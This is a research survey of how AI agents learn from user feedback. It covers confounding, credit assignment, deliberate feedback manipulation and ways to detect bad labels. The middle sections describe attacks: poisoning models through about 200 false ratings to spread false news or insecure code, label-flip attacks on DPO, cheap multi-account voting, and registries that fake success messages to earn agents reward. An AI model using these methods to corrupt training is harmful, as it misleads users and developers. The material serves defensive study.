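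Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates p and t together and counts each uncopied response as partly good and partly bad. On three preference datasets, they compared it with plain inverse-propensity weighting, which still treated not copying as disapproval. The table gives R², the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
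|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as disapproval | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Plain inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting helped little and made results worse on HelpSteer. ImplicitRM did clearly better, but the copying in the test was simulated from explicit ratings, so the test shows that the method works when users behave as the model assumes. ImplicitRM also assumes that every copy means approval, but a programmer may copy faulty code before finding the fault. And since only the product of p and t can be estimated from the logs, separating the two depends on the model's structure.

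### Users who write the prompts they rate

Users' aims can also be confounders. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions and also prefer detailed, technical answers. A reward model trained on their ratings may learn to favour jargon in answers to medical questions, whoever asks them.

The researchers tested this with a dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to provoke harmful answers. Simulated raters cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the researchers varied how often the raters' aims matched the type of prompt. When the aims always matched, three kinds of reward model scored just below 55% on prompts that didn't match the rater's aim, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose when the aims matched less often. Training the model to ignore clues about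 the type of prompt improved accuracy further. However, the reward models were given each rater's aim, which a live system usually doesn't have.

Qualities of the answers can be confounded in a similar way. In another of their experiments, a reward model was trained on pairs of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. When these qualities were uncorrelated in training, the model was right on 64.5% of test pairs where they conflicted, compared with 57.8% when the correlation was 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so ordinary preference data may already have much of this problem.

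### Why random assignment is stronger

If the developer assigns the style by coin flip, both styles get the same mix of easy and hard tasks, apart from chance. The plain averages then come out near 72.5% and 65% without anyone having to measure difficulty. Unlike weighting, which balances only recorded factors, random assignment also balances deadlines, moods and everything else missing from the log. In this example, about 600 tasks per style would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

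Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call randomised experiments the gold standard and recommend assigning both prompts and responses at random to a representative group of people. With randomly assigned prompts, however, the date repair could be rated by a stranger who does not know which date format the company uses. Developers can avoid this by having people rate the agent's work on their own requests and randomising only what the agent does. This gives a fair comparison only for the people who make such requests.

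Randomising also does not correct for feedback that goes missing afterwards. If style A's long plans annoy some users so much that they leave without rating, the remaining ratings are no longer a fair comparison, so the developer has to count those users as well.

### Which step deserves the credit

In a long task, a developer may know that the agent failed but not which action caused the failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the simplest feedback for a whole episode is a single bit that records whether the final state of a database is correct. The paper compares this to a customer confirming that a problem is solved.

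When a rollout receives only one final score, the basic update gives every action in it the same advantage. If an agent takes 200 actions, makes one serious mistake and fails, training makes all 200 actions less likely. This is correct on average, because harmless actions also occur in successful rollouts and their rewards and penalties cancel out, but the averaging can take a great many rollouts. If a mistake occurs in 1% of rollouts on comparable tasks and lowers the chance of success from 60% to 40%, detecting its effect with 80% probability takes about 47 occurrences, or 4,700 rollouts. If it lowers the chance by 2 percentage points instead of 20, detecting it takes about 100 times as many rollouts.

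Comparing rollouts to find the bad step reintroduces confounding. An agent may rerun the tests mainly when something has gone wrong, so reruns will be more common in failed attempts. A model trained on such records to score individual steps could learn to score testing as a cause of failure.

The comparison is cleaner if the developer can restore the files and conversation as they were at step 80, then have the agent try several actions there and finish the task from each. Differences in the average result then come from the action at that step. This is a randomised experiment within one task, but it multiplies the computation required, and developers cannot return a live user to an earlier step. Live systems therefore rely more on evidence about particular steps, such as error messages or the hints that Cursor inserts at a faulty turn.

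Without such evidence, it is safer to draw fewer conclusions from the outcome. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) describes an agent that stores lessons from its experience and tests them on later tasks. A successful episode counts in favor of the lessons being tested, while a failure counts against them only if the agent also got stuck in a loop. Each lesson gets at most one verdict per episode, however many steps it influenced, so one lucky episode cannot count as dozens of successes. The system can reject a lesson after at least two negative verdicts, if these outnumber the positive ones. The verdicts are still correlations, so a useless lesson that the agent happens to retrieve on easy tasks will look good.

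### Feedback for a policy already replaced

Late feedback often applies to a version of the agent that the developer has already replaced. With delays averaging 48 hours, half of the reverts arrive within about 33 hours. In that time, a developer on a five-hour cycle releases six new versions. Those versions may have learned from edits that were counted as successes too early, and they may have stopped making the kind of edits that users are now reverting.

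Reweighting old records is especially erratic for long tasks, because a record's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its actions. If the current version is 2% more likely to take each of 200 actions, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If it is 2% less likely, the weight is about 0.018. A few rollouts can therefore get almost all the weight even when the two versions behave almost identically at each step. Jackson and colleagues avoid most of this problem by training on fresh data, but an agent that works in the background for longer than one update cycle will be out of date before it gets any reaction.

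Frequent updates also complicate long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues point out that many long-term tests compare a control group with a product that keeps changing, so the result reflects the combined effect of all the changes. If a developer compares a frozen agent with one that updates every five hours, six months of data can show whether the training process helped, but not which of nearly 900 versions caused a fault.

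The late outcome is still good evidence about the output itself. The date repair is wrong whichever version wrote it, so a revert after three weeks can be used to correct the label in a reward model's training data, improve the estimate of how long such faults take to appear, or create a new test. The reward model or the test can then score the current version's output without attributing the old edit to that version.

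## Feedback meant to manipulate the agent

Some people will deliberately mislead the training system, because when an agent learns from its users, each user can influence what it does for everyone else. An attacker might want a coding agent to install a compromised package in strangers' projects, repeat a false claim about a company, or embarrass its developer.

### Who can attack

| Attacker | Controls | Does not control |
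|---|---|---|
| One user | Their own requests, ratings and edits | What the agent writes; other people's feedback |
| One person with many accounts | The same, from what look like independent users | What the agent writes |
| Hired rater | Labels on outputs that the developer selects | Usually, which outputs they see |
| Third party | A web page, package or tool output that the agent or judge reads | The request; the user's reaction |

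A hired rater can often do the most damage per label, because developers tend to trust paid annotators more than anonymous users. A person with many accounts has less influence per label but can fake agreement between independent users, which would otherwise be good evidence.

A third party can manipulate an agent's reward without rating anything. In OpenClaw-RL, for example, the judge votes +1 when a tool call runs without errors. Suppose a dubious package registry answers every request with a success message, while a reputable one reports errors when they occur. Agents that use the dubious registry will earn more reward. The users may all be honest, so checking their accounts would not reveal the problem. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that material posted by ordinary web users can poison agents that do research online. If a developer then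 trains on the affected sessions, the agent could keep the error after the material is removed.

### Tay and the trolls

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to get smarter through conversation. Malicious users sent it offensive messages, it began posting racist ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of the worst posts only repeated what a user had told Tay to say, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour was learned.

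Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how a system could learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls. They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages from about 200 examples labelled by simulated users, each of whom labelled about ten. One filter trained models on part of the data, used them to predict the remaining labels, and removed examples where the user's label differed from the prediction. Another first removed all examples from users whose labels differed from the predictions too often, then removed individual examples from the remaining users. The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean data.

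| Users | No filter | Remove examples | Remove users and examples | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All helpful | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Half give the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Half label everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Half send only subtle unsafe messages, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

A user's history helps because trolls tend to reoffend. But none of the methods Ju and colleagues tried did better than unfiltered training against what they call "gaslight trolls", shown in the last row. One likely reason is that nobody else correctly labeled messages of that kind, so the filter had nothing to compare the trolls' false labels with. An attacker who promotes an obscure package has the same advantage if no honest user ever rates it.

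Ju and colleagues also examined conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta. Paid reviewers judged 31% of people's messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. As before, taking the user's other messages into account improved detection. However, the test measured detection of bad messages rather than false ratings, which can also come from polite users.

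### Changing a model by rating its answers

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user could give a model false beliefs through ratings alone. The attacker chooses the request and the rating, but the model writes every answer, so the attack works only if the model sometimes produces the answer the attacker wants to reward.

The researchers, most of them at MIT, trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Their main training set had 2,000 records, 10% of them poisoned and the rest from a public preference dataset. They used KTO, an algorithm that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of paired comparisons. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's answer from two options.

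| Attacker's goal | Without poisoned ratings | With poisoned ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an imaginary animal | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the requests |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% |
| Code that skips a security check | Not reported | 53% |

Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

About 100 poisoned ratings were enough to have a statistically significant effect on the false news. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary records, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, not on their share of the data, as with poisoned documents in pretraining. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel the attack because most of that feedback concerns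 other subjects.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 records, of which 10% to 40% were poisoned, the model reverted to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 records were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions with the standard 200 poisoned records. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. This is a concern for coding agents, since most models can already write insecure code in many ways.

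The results also depended on the algorithm. With DPO, the poisoned answer appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended ones. These rates are far below the 51% to 65% that Hillel and colleagues report for KTO on the same task, although they call the two algorithms' results comparable.

The researchers could not test the safeguards of commercial systems, and both models they trained were small. GPT-5 produced the attacker's text in 43% of 150 attempts, so a stronger model will not necessarily refuse to write it, but the researchers could not train GPT-5 on the ratings. The study therefore shows that this route of attack exists, but not that a stranger could use it against a leading product.

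### How many false choices an attack needs

Theory helps explain when the number of manipulated records matters more than their share of the dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who can reverse some of the recorded choices in a DPO dataset but cannot add records, which is roughly the position of a hired rater. The paper assumes a log-linear policy, in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed list of features.

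Let v be the difference in features between the recorded winner and loser, and s the value of the sigmoid in the DPO loss for that pair. The pair contributes −β(1 − s)·v to the gradient of the loss. If the attacker reverses the choice, it contributes βs·v instead. The change is

βs·v + β(1 − s)·v = β·v

which is the same at every stage of training because s cancels out. To make training settle on a chosen target policy, the attacker needs a set of reversals whose changes add up to −g, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target. Each change has a length of at most 2β, so

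number of reversals ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β

For example, if β is 0.1 and g has a length of 40, the attacker needs at least 200 reversals. Determining whether any set of reversals reaches the target is computationally hard in general, and the attacker must know the dataset to attempt it.

The clean loss is a sum over records, so ten times as many similar records make g about ten times as long and require about ten times as many reversals. The attacker therefore needs to control a roughly constant share of these records. But records that do not involve the features the attacker wants to change add nothing to g. This may be why 10,000 unrelated records offered so little protection in the MIT study. If thousands of honest users rated answers about the same company, the attacker would probably need many more false ratings.

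*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who adds preference pairs to impose a whole target policy. According to Yang and colleagues, the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the original dataset. The paper also finds that, under attack, DPO tends to stay closer to its starting model than training with a separate reward model does, especially when the target policy is far from that model. That fits the weak DPO results at MIT, although KTO has no separate reward model either.

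The fixed effect of a reversal also suggests a defence. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate β·‖v‖ for every pair before training and remove the K pairs with the highest values, without trying to identify the attacked ones. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. They tested both versions on 160,000 pairs, with 30% of the choices reversed, and measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean data.

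When the attacker reversed the pairs with the greatest effect, removal cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. Against an attacker with a particular target policy, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The distance was 0.130 with the penalty alone, and adding removal reduced it only to 0.118. When attacks were small, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The developer must also choose K in advance. If K is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, removal discards sound comparisons between very different answers, which are often the most informative.

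### Loss that grows with the corruption

Even the best algorithm loses something to false feedback. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a system that shows two outputs in each of T rounds and learns which one the user prefers. An adversary sees both the outputs and the true choice, and can reverse up to C choices. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always showing the best output. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm keeps it to

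d√T + dC

where d is the number of features that determine the reward. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is the cost of the attack. With ten features and a million rounds, the first term is 10,000. A thousand reversed choices, only 0.1% of the total, add another 10,000.

Dividing by T gives the average loss per round, d/√T + dC/T. If C stays fixed, both terms shrink as T grows. If the attacker keeps reversing 0.1% of choices, the second term stays at 0.01 however long the system runs. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Some earlier methods for learning from numerical rewards had guarantees in which C multiplied the d√T term, giving a bound on total loss of dC√T, or 10 million with the same numbers.

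The algorithm gives less weight to feedback on comparisons it is uncertain about. A lie about a familiar kind of task has little effect because many honest choices contradict it, but there may be no honest choices to contradict a lie about an unfamiliar kind. However, the algorithm also gives less weight to honest feedback on unfamiliar tasks.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) gives similar guarantees for a fixed dataset in which an attacker has corrupted a share ε of the pairs. The guarantees depend on how well the data cover the behaviours the policy might learn. Such guarantees limit the total or average loss. An agent that installs a compromised package in one project in 100,000 loses very little average reward, but the attack may still have achieved its purpose.

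### A limit for each account

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings from one account can count. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) works out what an attack then costs on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_setup

Here N is the number of votes the attacker needs, m is the vote limit per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. The other terms are the prices of an account, a vote and any preparation.

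Suppose that an attacker needs 200 false ratings, as in the main MIT experiments. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking, assumes $3 per account and 5 cents per vote. Suppose also that the agent has 1,000 honest raters, of whom 900 give two ratings each and 100 give 50 each. With no preparation costs, the limits have these effects:

| Limit per account | Accounts the attacker needs | Cost | Honest ratings kept | Attacker's share |
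|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $13 | 6,800 | 2.9% |
| 20 | 10 | $40 | 3,800 | 5% |
| 5 | 40 | $130 | 2,300 | 8% |
| 1 | 200 | $610 | 1,000 | 17% |

A limit of five ratings per account works very well against an attacker with one account, because only five of the 200 false ratings count. Against an attacker with 40 accounts, the limit raises the price of the attack to $130, but it also nearly triples the attacker's share of the counted ratings, because it discards two-thirds of the honest ratings and none of the false ones. The attacker can reuse the accounts in the next training cycle and pay only for the ratings.

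*Gaming Consensus* points out that counting the ratings of only a random 1% of accounts would force the attacker to open 100 times as many. With a limit of five, the attack would cost about $13,000. But the developer would also lose 99% of the honest feedback, a serious loss when users rate fewer than one answer in 100.

Requiring a login tied to a phone number or an established social media profile makes each account more expensive for an attacker. Most honest users already have one of these, so the requirement adds little work for them, though some may behave differently without anonymity. The developer can also test whether an account's votes look normal. In simulations for Chatbot Arena, such a test caught attackers who voted at random when their target model was not in the comparison, but not those who followed the public rankings instead. Publishing slightly inaccurate rankings exposed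 the copying, but it also made the rankings less useful.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* concludes that these measures make an attack more expensive but do not rule it out, because a rich attacker can hire real people to vote. At the time of the study, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings.

### Reputation and robust averages

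A reputation system gives an account little weight until its feedback has proved reliable, for instance by agreeing with trusted checks. This makes new fake accounts less useful, but an attacker can build up their reputations first. Forty accounts would have excellent average reliability if each rated hundreds of ordinary edits honestly and lied only about the compromised package.

*Needs More Ratings* (2026) simulates coordinated voting on Community Notes, which the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts. The table shows the share of unpublished notes that attackers could get published.

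| Accounts used | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2.1% | 32.1% | 69.5% |
| Established | 4.0% | 18.3% | 66.5% |

The simulation makes generous assumptions about what new accounts can do, so these figures do not show that an account's history is useless to an attacker. Still, 20 accounts of either kind were enough to publish about two-thirds of the targets.

Removing fake accounts can leave little feedback to learn from. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines public ratings of AI agents listed under ERC-8004, a blockchain standard, and identifies groups of suspected fake reviewers whose accounts were funded from the same sources. Without those reviews, many agents have no ratings. Their developers cannot calculate a corrected score from what remains and have to collect new evidence.

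Robust aggregation is meant to limit the influence of unusual contributions without identifying who sent them. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests this in federated learning, where hospitals train a shared model by sending updates instead of patients' records. Without an attack, the model had an AUC of 0.889, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When a third of the participants were fake and the system simply averaged all the updates, the AUC was 0.568.

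A defence that compared the size of each update with the median failed once 60% of the participants were fake, because the attacker then controlled the median. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants who send similar updates, kept the score at 0.888 even with a fake majority, as long as the fakes sent identical updates. When the fakes adapted, FoolsGold reduced the weight of the honest participants instead. Five fakes increased their share of the total weight from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26. When applied to feedback, giving less weight to similar records also penalises honest users who agree.

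### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters mean no harm but want the agent to suit them better than it suits others. Suppose five raters want answers of 100, 150, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the developer uses the average, 230. The last rater can raise the average to 400 by claiming to want 1,250 words. If the developer uses the median, 200, exaggerating has no effect. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences.

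The problem is harder when outputs have several qualities. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that works equally well for code. One rater cares only about speed and another only about readability. Program A scores 0.5 on both, while program B scores 0.75 for speed and 0 for readability. The raters' combined benefit is 1 from A and 0.75 from B, so a system that maximises the total chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike readability as much as they like speed, A's apparent total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, and the system chooses B. The first rater's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

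In the worst case, a single rater who misreports strategically can make the result of a standard method almost arbitrarily bad. But a fully strategyproof method, in which no rater can gain by misreporting, may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit with k raters, or 10% with ten. The proof of this limit uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one rater or always choose between the same two options.

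Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result within those margins. This leaves raters only a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as the data grow. Apart from constants and a factor for how well the data cover the possible policies, the loss of total benefit is at most

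√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each rater. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average. The second becomes as small as the first only when n reaches k³, which means 1,000 comparisons each for ten raters and a million each for 100. These are upper limits, so actual losses may be smaller, but they show why the method suits a small paid team better than a crowd of users who each leave two ratings.

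The method also assumes that a policy can change each feature without affecting the others, but real agents face trade-offs, such as between thoroughness and speed. The results are theoretical and treat each rater as one person. A median stops one rater from gaining by exaggeration, but not somebody who controls most of the accounts.

### Separating feedback by trust

Developers can limit the damage from fake accounts by capping the influence of a whole class of feedback. If anonymous ratings together make up at most 10% of each update, an attacker who opens another 1,000 anonymous accounts cannot exceed that share, but can crowd out honest anonymous users. The cap has to be low, because poisoned ratings made up only 10% of the data in the main MIT experiments. The cap works best when trusted raters cover the same subjects as the attacker and can outvote them.

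A stricter separation lets each user's feedback change only that user's agent. An attacker with 40 accounts could then corrupt only the agents belonging to those accounts. But agents would no longer learn from other people's feedback, which made training faster in the OpenClaw-RL experiments. As a middle option, a company could share what the agent learns among its own employees, whom it can identify and who have less reason to sabotage the agent.

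The judge should treat evidence from third parties separately from other evidence. When an agent installs a package, the judge can rely on tests that the developer runs in a separate environment and ignore any success message from the package. Similarly, a shop's web page saying that an order succeeded is much weaker evidence than a charge on the customer's account, because the shop's owner can write whatever earns the agent a reward.

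## Detecting bad feedback

A false rating from an attacker and a correct one from a specialist can look the same in a log. To tell whether a score is wrong, a developer has to compare it with something else, such as other people's ratings, the rest of the training data, a different signal about the same behaviour, or the agent's past. Every comparison misses errors that affect both things being compared.

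### Comparing raters

The most direct way for a developer to test a rater is to mix known-answer items, which are outputs a trusted check has already judged, into the rater's ordinary work. The share of bad outputs the rater accepts is their false-positive rate, and the share of good outputs they reject is their false-negative rate. Short tests give rough estimates. A rater who gets 2 of 20 items wrong could have a true error rate from about 1% to 32%, while 20 wrong out of 200 narrows the range to about 6% to 15%.

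Known-answer items tend to be clear cases, because developers rarely know the answers to the hard ones, so a rater's real error rate may be higher than the rate measured on these items. Raters who recognise the items can also take more care with them. Users, such as programmers working with a coding agent, have not agreed to be tested, so the developer can only run trusted checks on outputs that users have already rated.

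Developers can also have two people rate the same output to estimate the raters' error rate without an answer key. If each rater is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, they disagree in 2e(1 − e) of cases, so a disagreement rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. But this method misses errors that both raters make, such as when both approve a faulty date function that neither has run.

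Automated judges often make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a panel of nine judges whose votes were about as informative as those of two independent judges. This corresponds to an average correlation c of 0.44 between the judges' errors, by the usual formula for correlated measurements, n/(1 + (n − 1)c). Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between that panel and nine independent judges.

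The Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates the raters' reliability and the correct answers together when the developer knows neither. Let s_k be the share of good outputs that rater k accepts, f_k the share of bad outputs that rater k accepts, and π the share of all outputs that are good. The odds that a particular output is good are

π/(1 − π) · Π_k L_k

where L_k is s_k/f_k if rater k accepted the output and (1 − s_k)/(1 − f_k) if they rejected it. The calculation starts by treating majority votes as the correct answers and uses them to estimate each rater's rates. It then recomputes the odds with those rates and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

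Suppose half of all outputs are good. Rater A accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, while raters B and C are careless and accept 60% of good ones and 40% of bad ones. If B and C accept an output that A rejects, the odds that it is good are (0.1/0.9) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) = 0.25, which is only a 20% chance, even though it won the vote two to one.

The model needs many outputs with several ratings each, so it suits paid annotators better than users, who usually rate outputs that nobody else sees. It also assumes that raters err independently. If forty fake accounts praise a compromised package and ten honest users object, the model will treat the fake accounts as the reliable ones.

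In the three-annotator experiment at Meta, Nie and colleagues found that agreement among the annotators mattered more for testing a reward model than for training it. The table shows how often reward models matched two kinds of test label, depending on which of the annotators' opinions they were trained on.

| Labels used for training | Match with one random annotator | Match with unanimous annotators |
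|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All opinions, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random opinion per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on any of the three selections improved agreement with unanimous labels by about 4 points, but most of this gain disappeared when the test labels were single opinions. If a share ε of test labels is wrong at random, the measured gain is only 1 − 2ε times the real one, so with 30% wrong labels a gain of 4 points shrinks to 1.6. A team that tested only on single opinions could easily have concluded that its new data were useless. But unanimous pairs are also easier, so a test limited to them is a poor measure of performance on close calls.

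### Comparing a record with the rest of the data

When only one person has rated an output, a model trained on all the ratings can predict what that rating should have been. The training loss is higher when the model gave the actual rating a lower probability. If the model gives approval a 95% probability, an approval has a loss of 0.05 and a disapproval a loss of 3. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a high loss early in training suggests that the rating is wrong.

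*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) trained agents from partly incorrect feedback on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. A program acted as the teacher, approving or disapproving of individual actions, and the researchers reversed 30% or 40% of its verdicts at random. A classifier learned to predict the verdicts, starting from a small set of correct ones. The method then ranked the verdicts in each batch by the classifier's loss, kept those with the lowest losses and reversed some of those with the highest.

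With 30% of verdicts wrong, agents using the filter learned all three tasks. At 40%, they still did better than agents without it, but the spacecraft-landing agent fell short of the score that counts as success. The filter's classifier also had to keep training. In the pole task with 30% errors and 25 clean examples, a classifier frozen after its initial training produced batches of verdicts that were about 70% correct, no better than using every verdict, because the agent had moved on to situations that weren't in the classifier's training data. When the classifier continued to train on the filtered verdicts, the batches became about 95% correct.

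CANDERE-COACH needs to know the share of wrong verdicts in advance. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, derive a threshold that does not depend on it. If the loss on every correct label is at most ρ, the model gives the right choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ). The wrong choice then has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so a wrong label must have a loss of at least

−ln(1 − e^(−ρ))

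For ρ = 0.1, this minimum is 2.35. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it accepted in the previous update and approximates the formula. Because unfamiliar behaviour also produces high losses, it raises the threshold by three standard deviations of the losses at first and by one later. RIME trains on labels whose losses fall below the threshold. It reverses a label only if the model gives it a probability below one in a thousand, and it leaves the remaining labels out of that update.

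When 30% of the preferences were wrong, a simulated robot trained with RIME pressed a button 80% of the time, compared with 22% for the same system without RIME. Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices conflicted with a reward function written by experts. The robot still learned consecutive backflips from 100 such choices, which suggests RIME can work despite real human mistakes, though this was a single small test. More errors also required more feedback. With 30% errors, halving the number of preferences reduced success at the button task from 80% to 39%.

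High loss reveals only errors that contradict the pattern a model has learned. If bad edits in neglected files nearly always survive, the model will learn this pattern and the false rewards will have a low loss. The labels with a high loss will come from the few users who open those files and revert the edits. Gupta and Joshi report a similar weakness in learning from preferences. When errors depended on features of the behaviour, a leading method designed for noisy labels sometimes did worse than a method with no special treatment of noise.

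### Calibrating with a few clean labels

A small set of trusted labels can show where the errors are concentrated. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate false-positive and false-negative rates for every record. Noisy records alone cannot determine these rates, because a 70% approval rate could mean either that 70% of the outputs are good or that all are good and 30% of the labels are wrong.

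A small network first estimates both error rates for each record. The method uses these rates in the backward correction for random errors to estimate the true preference. It then compares the corrected records with the clean ones using optimal transport, which matches the two sets so that the total difference in content and preference between matched records is as small as possible. Training adjusts the estimated rates until this total is low. If answers that resemble a noisy record have the opposite label in the clean set, the network learns to give that record a high error rate. A reward model then trains on all the records with the estimated corrections.

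In each of three datasets, the researchers kept 5% of the labels clean and corrupted the rest. The table gives R² on clean test labels, where a negative value means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all records | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| TrainRef, the best rival method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
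| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement over a single error rate came from letting the rate vary. CleanRM's lead over TrainRef was small, and several other methods had lower average absolute errors. The researchers simulated the errors with a reward model much like the ones they were testing, so the error rates followed patterns that such a model could learn. Real users' mistakes may depend on facts missing from the record, such as whether the programmer ran the code.

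Collecting the clean labels also takes a lot of work. For a million ratings, a 5% clean set would require 50,000 trusted checks. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the data, which would still mean 30,000 checks.

### Committees of reward models

Models trained on other data provide a more independent comparison. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning datasets of human and machine preferences. One method flagged a pair if more than half of a committee of six public reward models preferred the answer the original rater had rejected. Another used GPT-4o as a single judge to score both answers. A third instead trained eight reward models on the dataset itself and flagged the pairs where the recorded winner scored lowest relative to the other answer.

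Nobody knew which labels were wrong, so the researchers judged the flags indirectly. They trained Llama3-8B on only the unflagged pairs and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

| Who flagged the pairs | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reward models trained on the same data | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
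| More than half of the committee | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| The whole committee | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

The majority committee had the highest score on all four datasets. Part of this advantage may be circular, because the committee and the final scorer were both reward models and probably scored responses similarly. The last row is also puzzling. Leaving out the pairs that the whole committee flagged nearly halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, but leaving out those same pairs along with the others that a majority flagged raised it by a third. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of the figures.

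Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the majority had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products, so the committee was partly detecting prompts that had no good answer. Some of the flagged labels were correct. When the committee and GPT-4o disagreed on Anthropic-HH, the two answers were usually about equally good or equally harmful. Yeh and Li could not calculate how many wrong labels either method missed or how many correct ones it flagged.

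Like any judge that sees only the text, a committee can also reject a user's valid correction.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much one training record affects a model's performance on a trusted validation set. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply it to reward models. For a record d, the influence is

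I(d) = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the loss on that record, and ∇L_val is the gradient of the loss on the validation set. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A positive value means that giving the record more weight would make the model worse on the trusted examples.

Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 records, the compression took 11.1 hours and the remaining calculation took 92 seconds. An earlier approximation took 28.8 hours.

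In one experiment, researchers planted errors that favoured long answers in 6.56% of 15,000 labels and used a validation set in which the better answers were concise. A record with a planted error had a higher influence score than a normal one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 71% for planted errors that favoured flattery. Other ways of scoring records reached about 60%.

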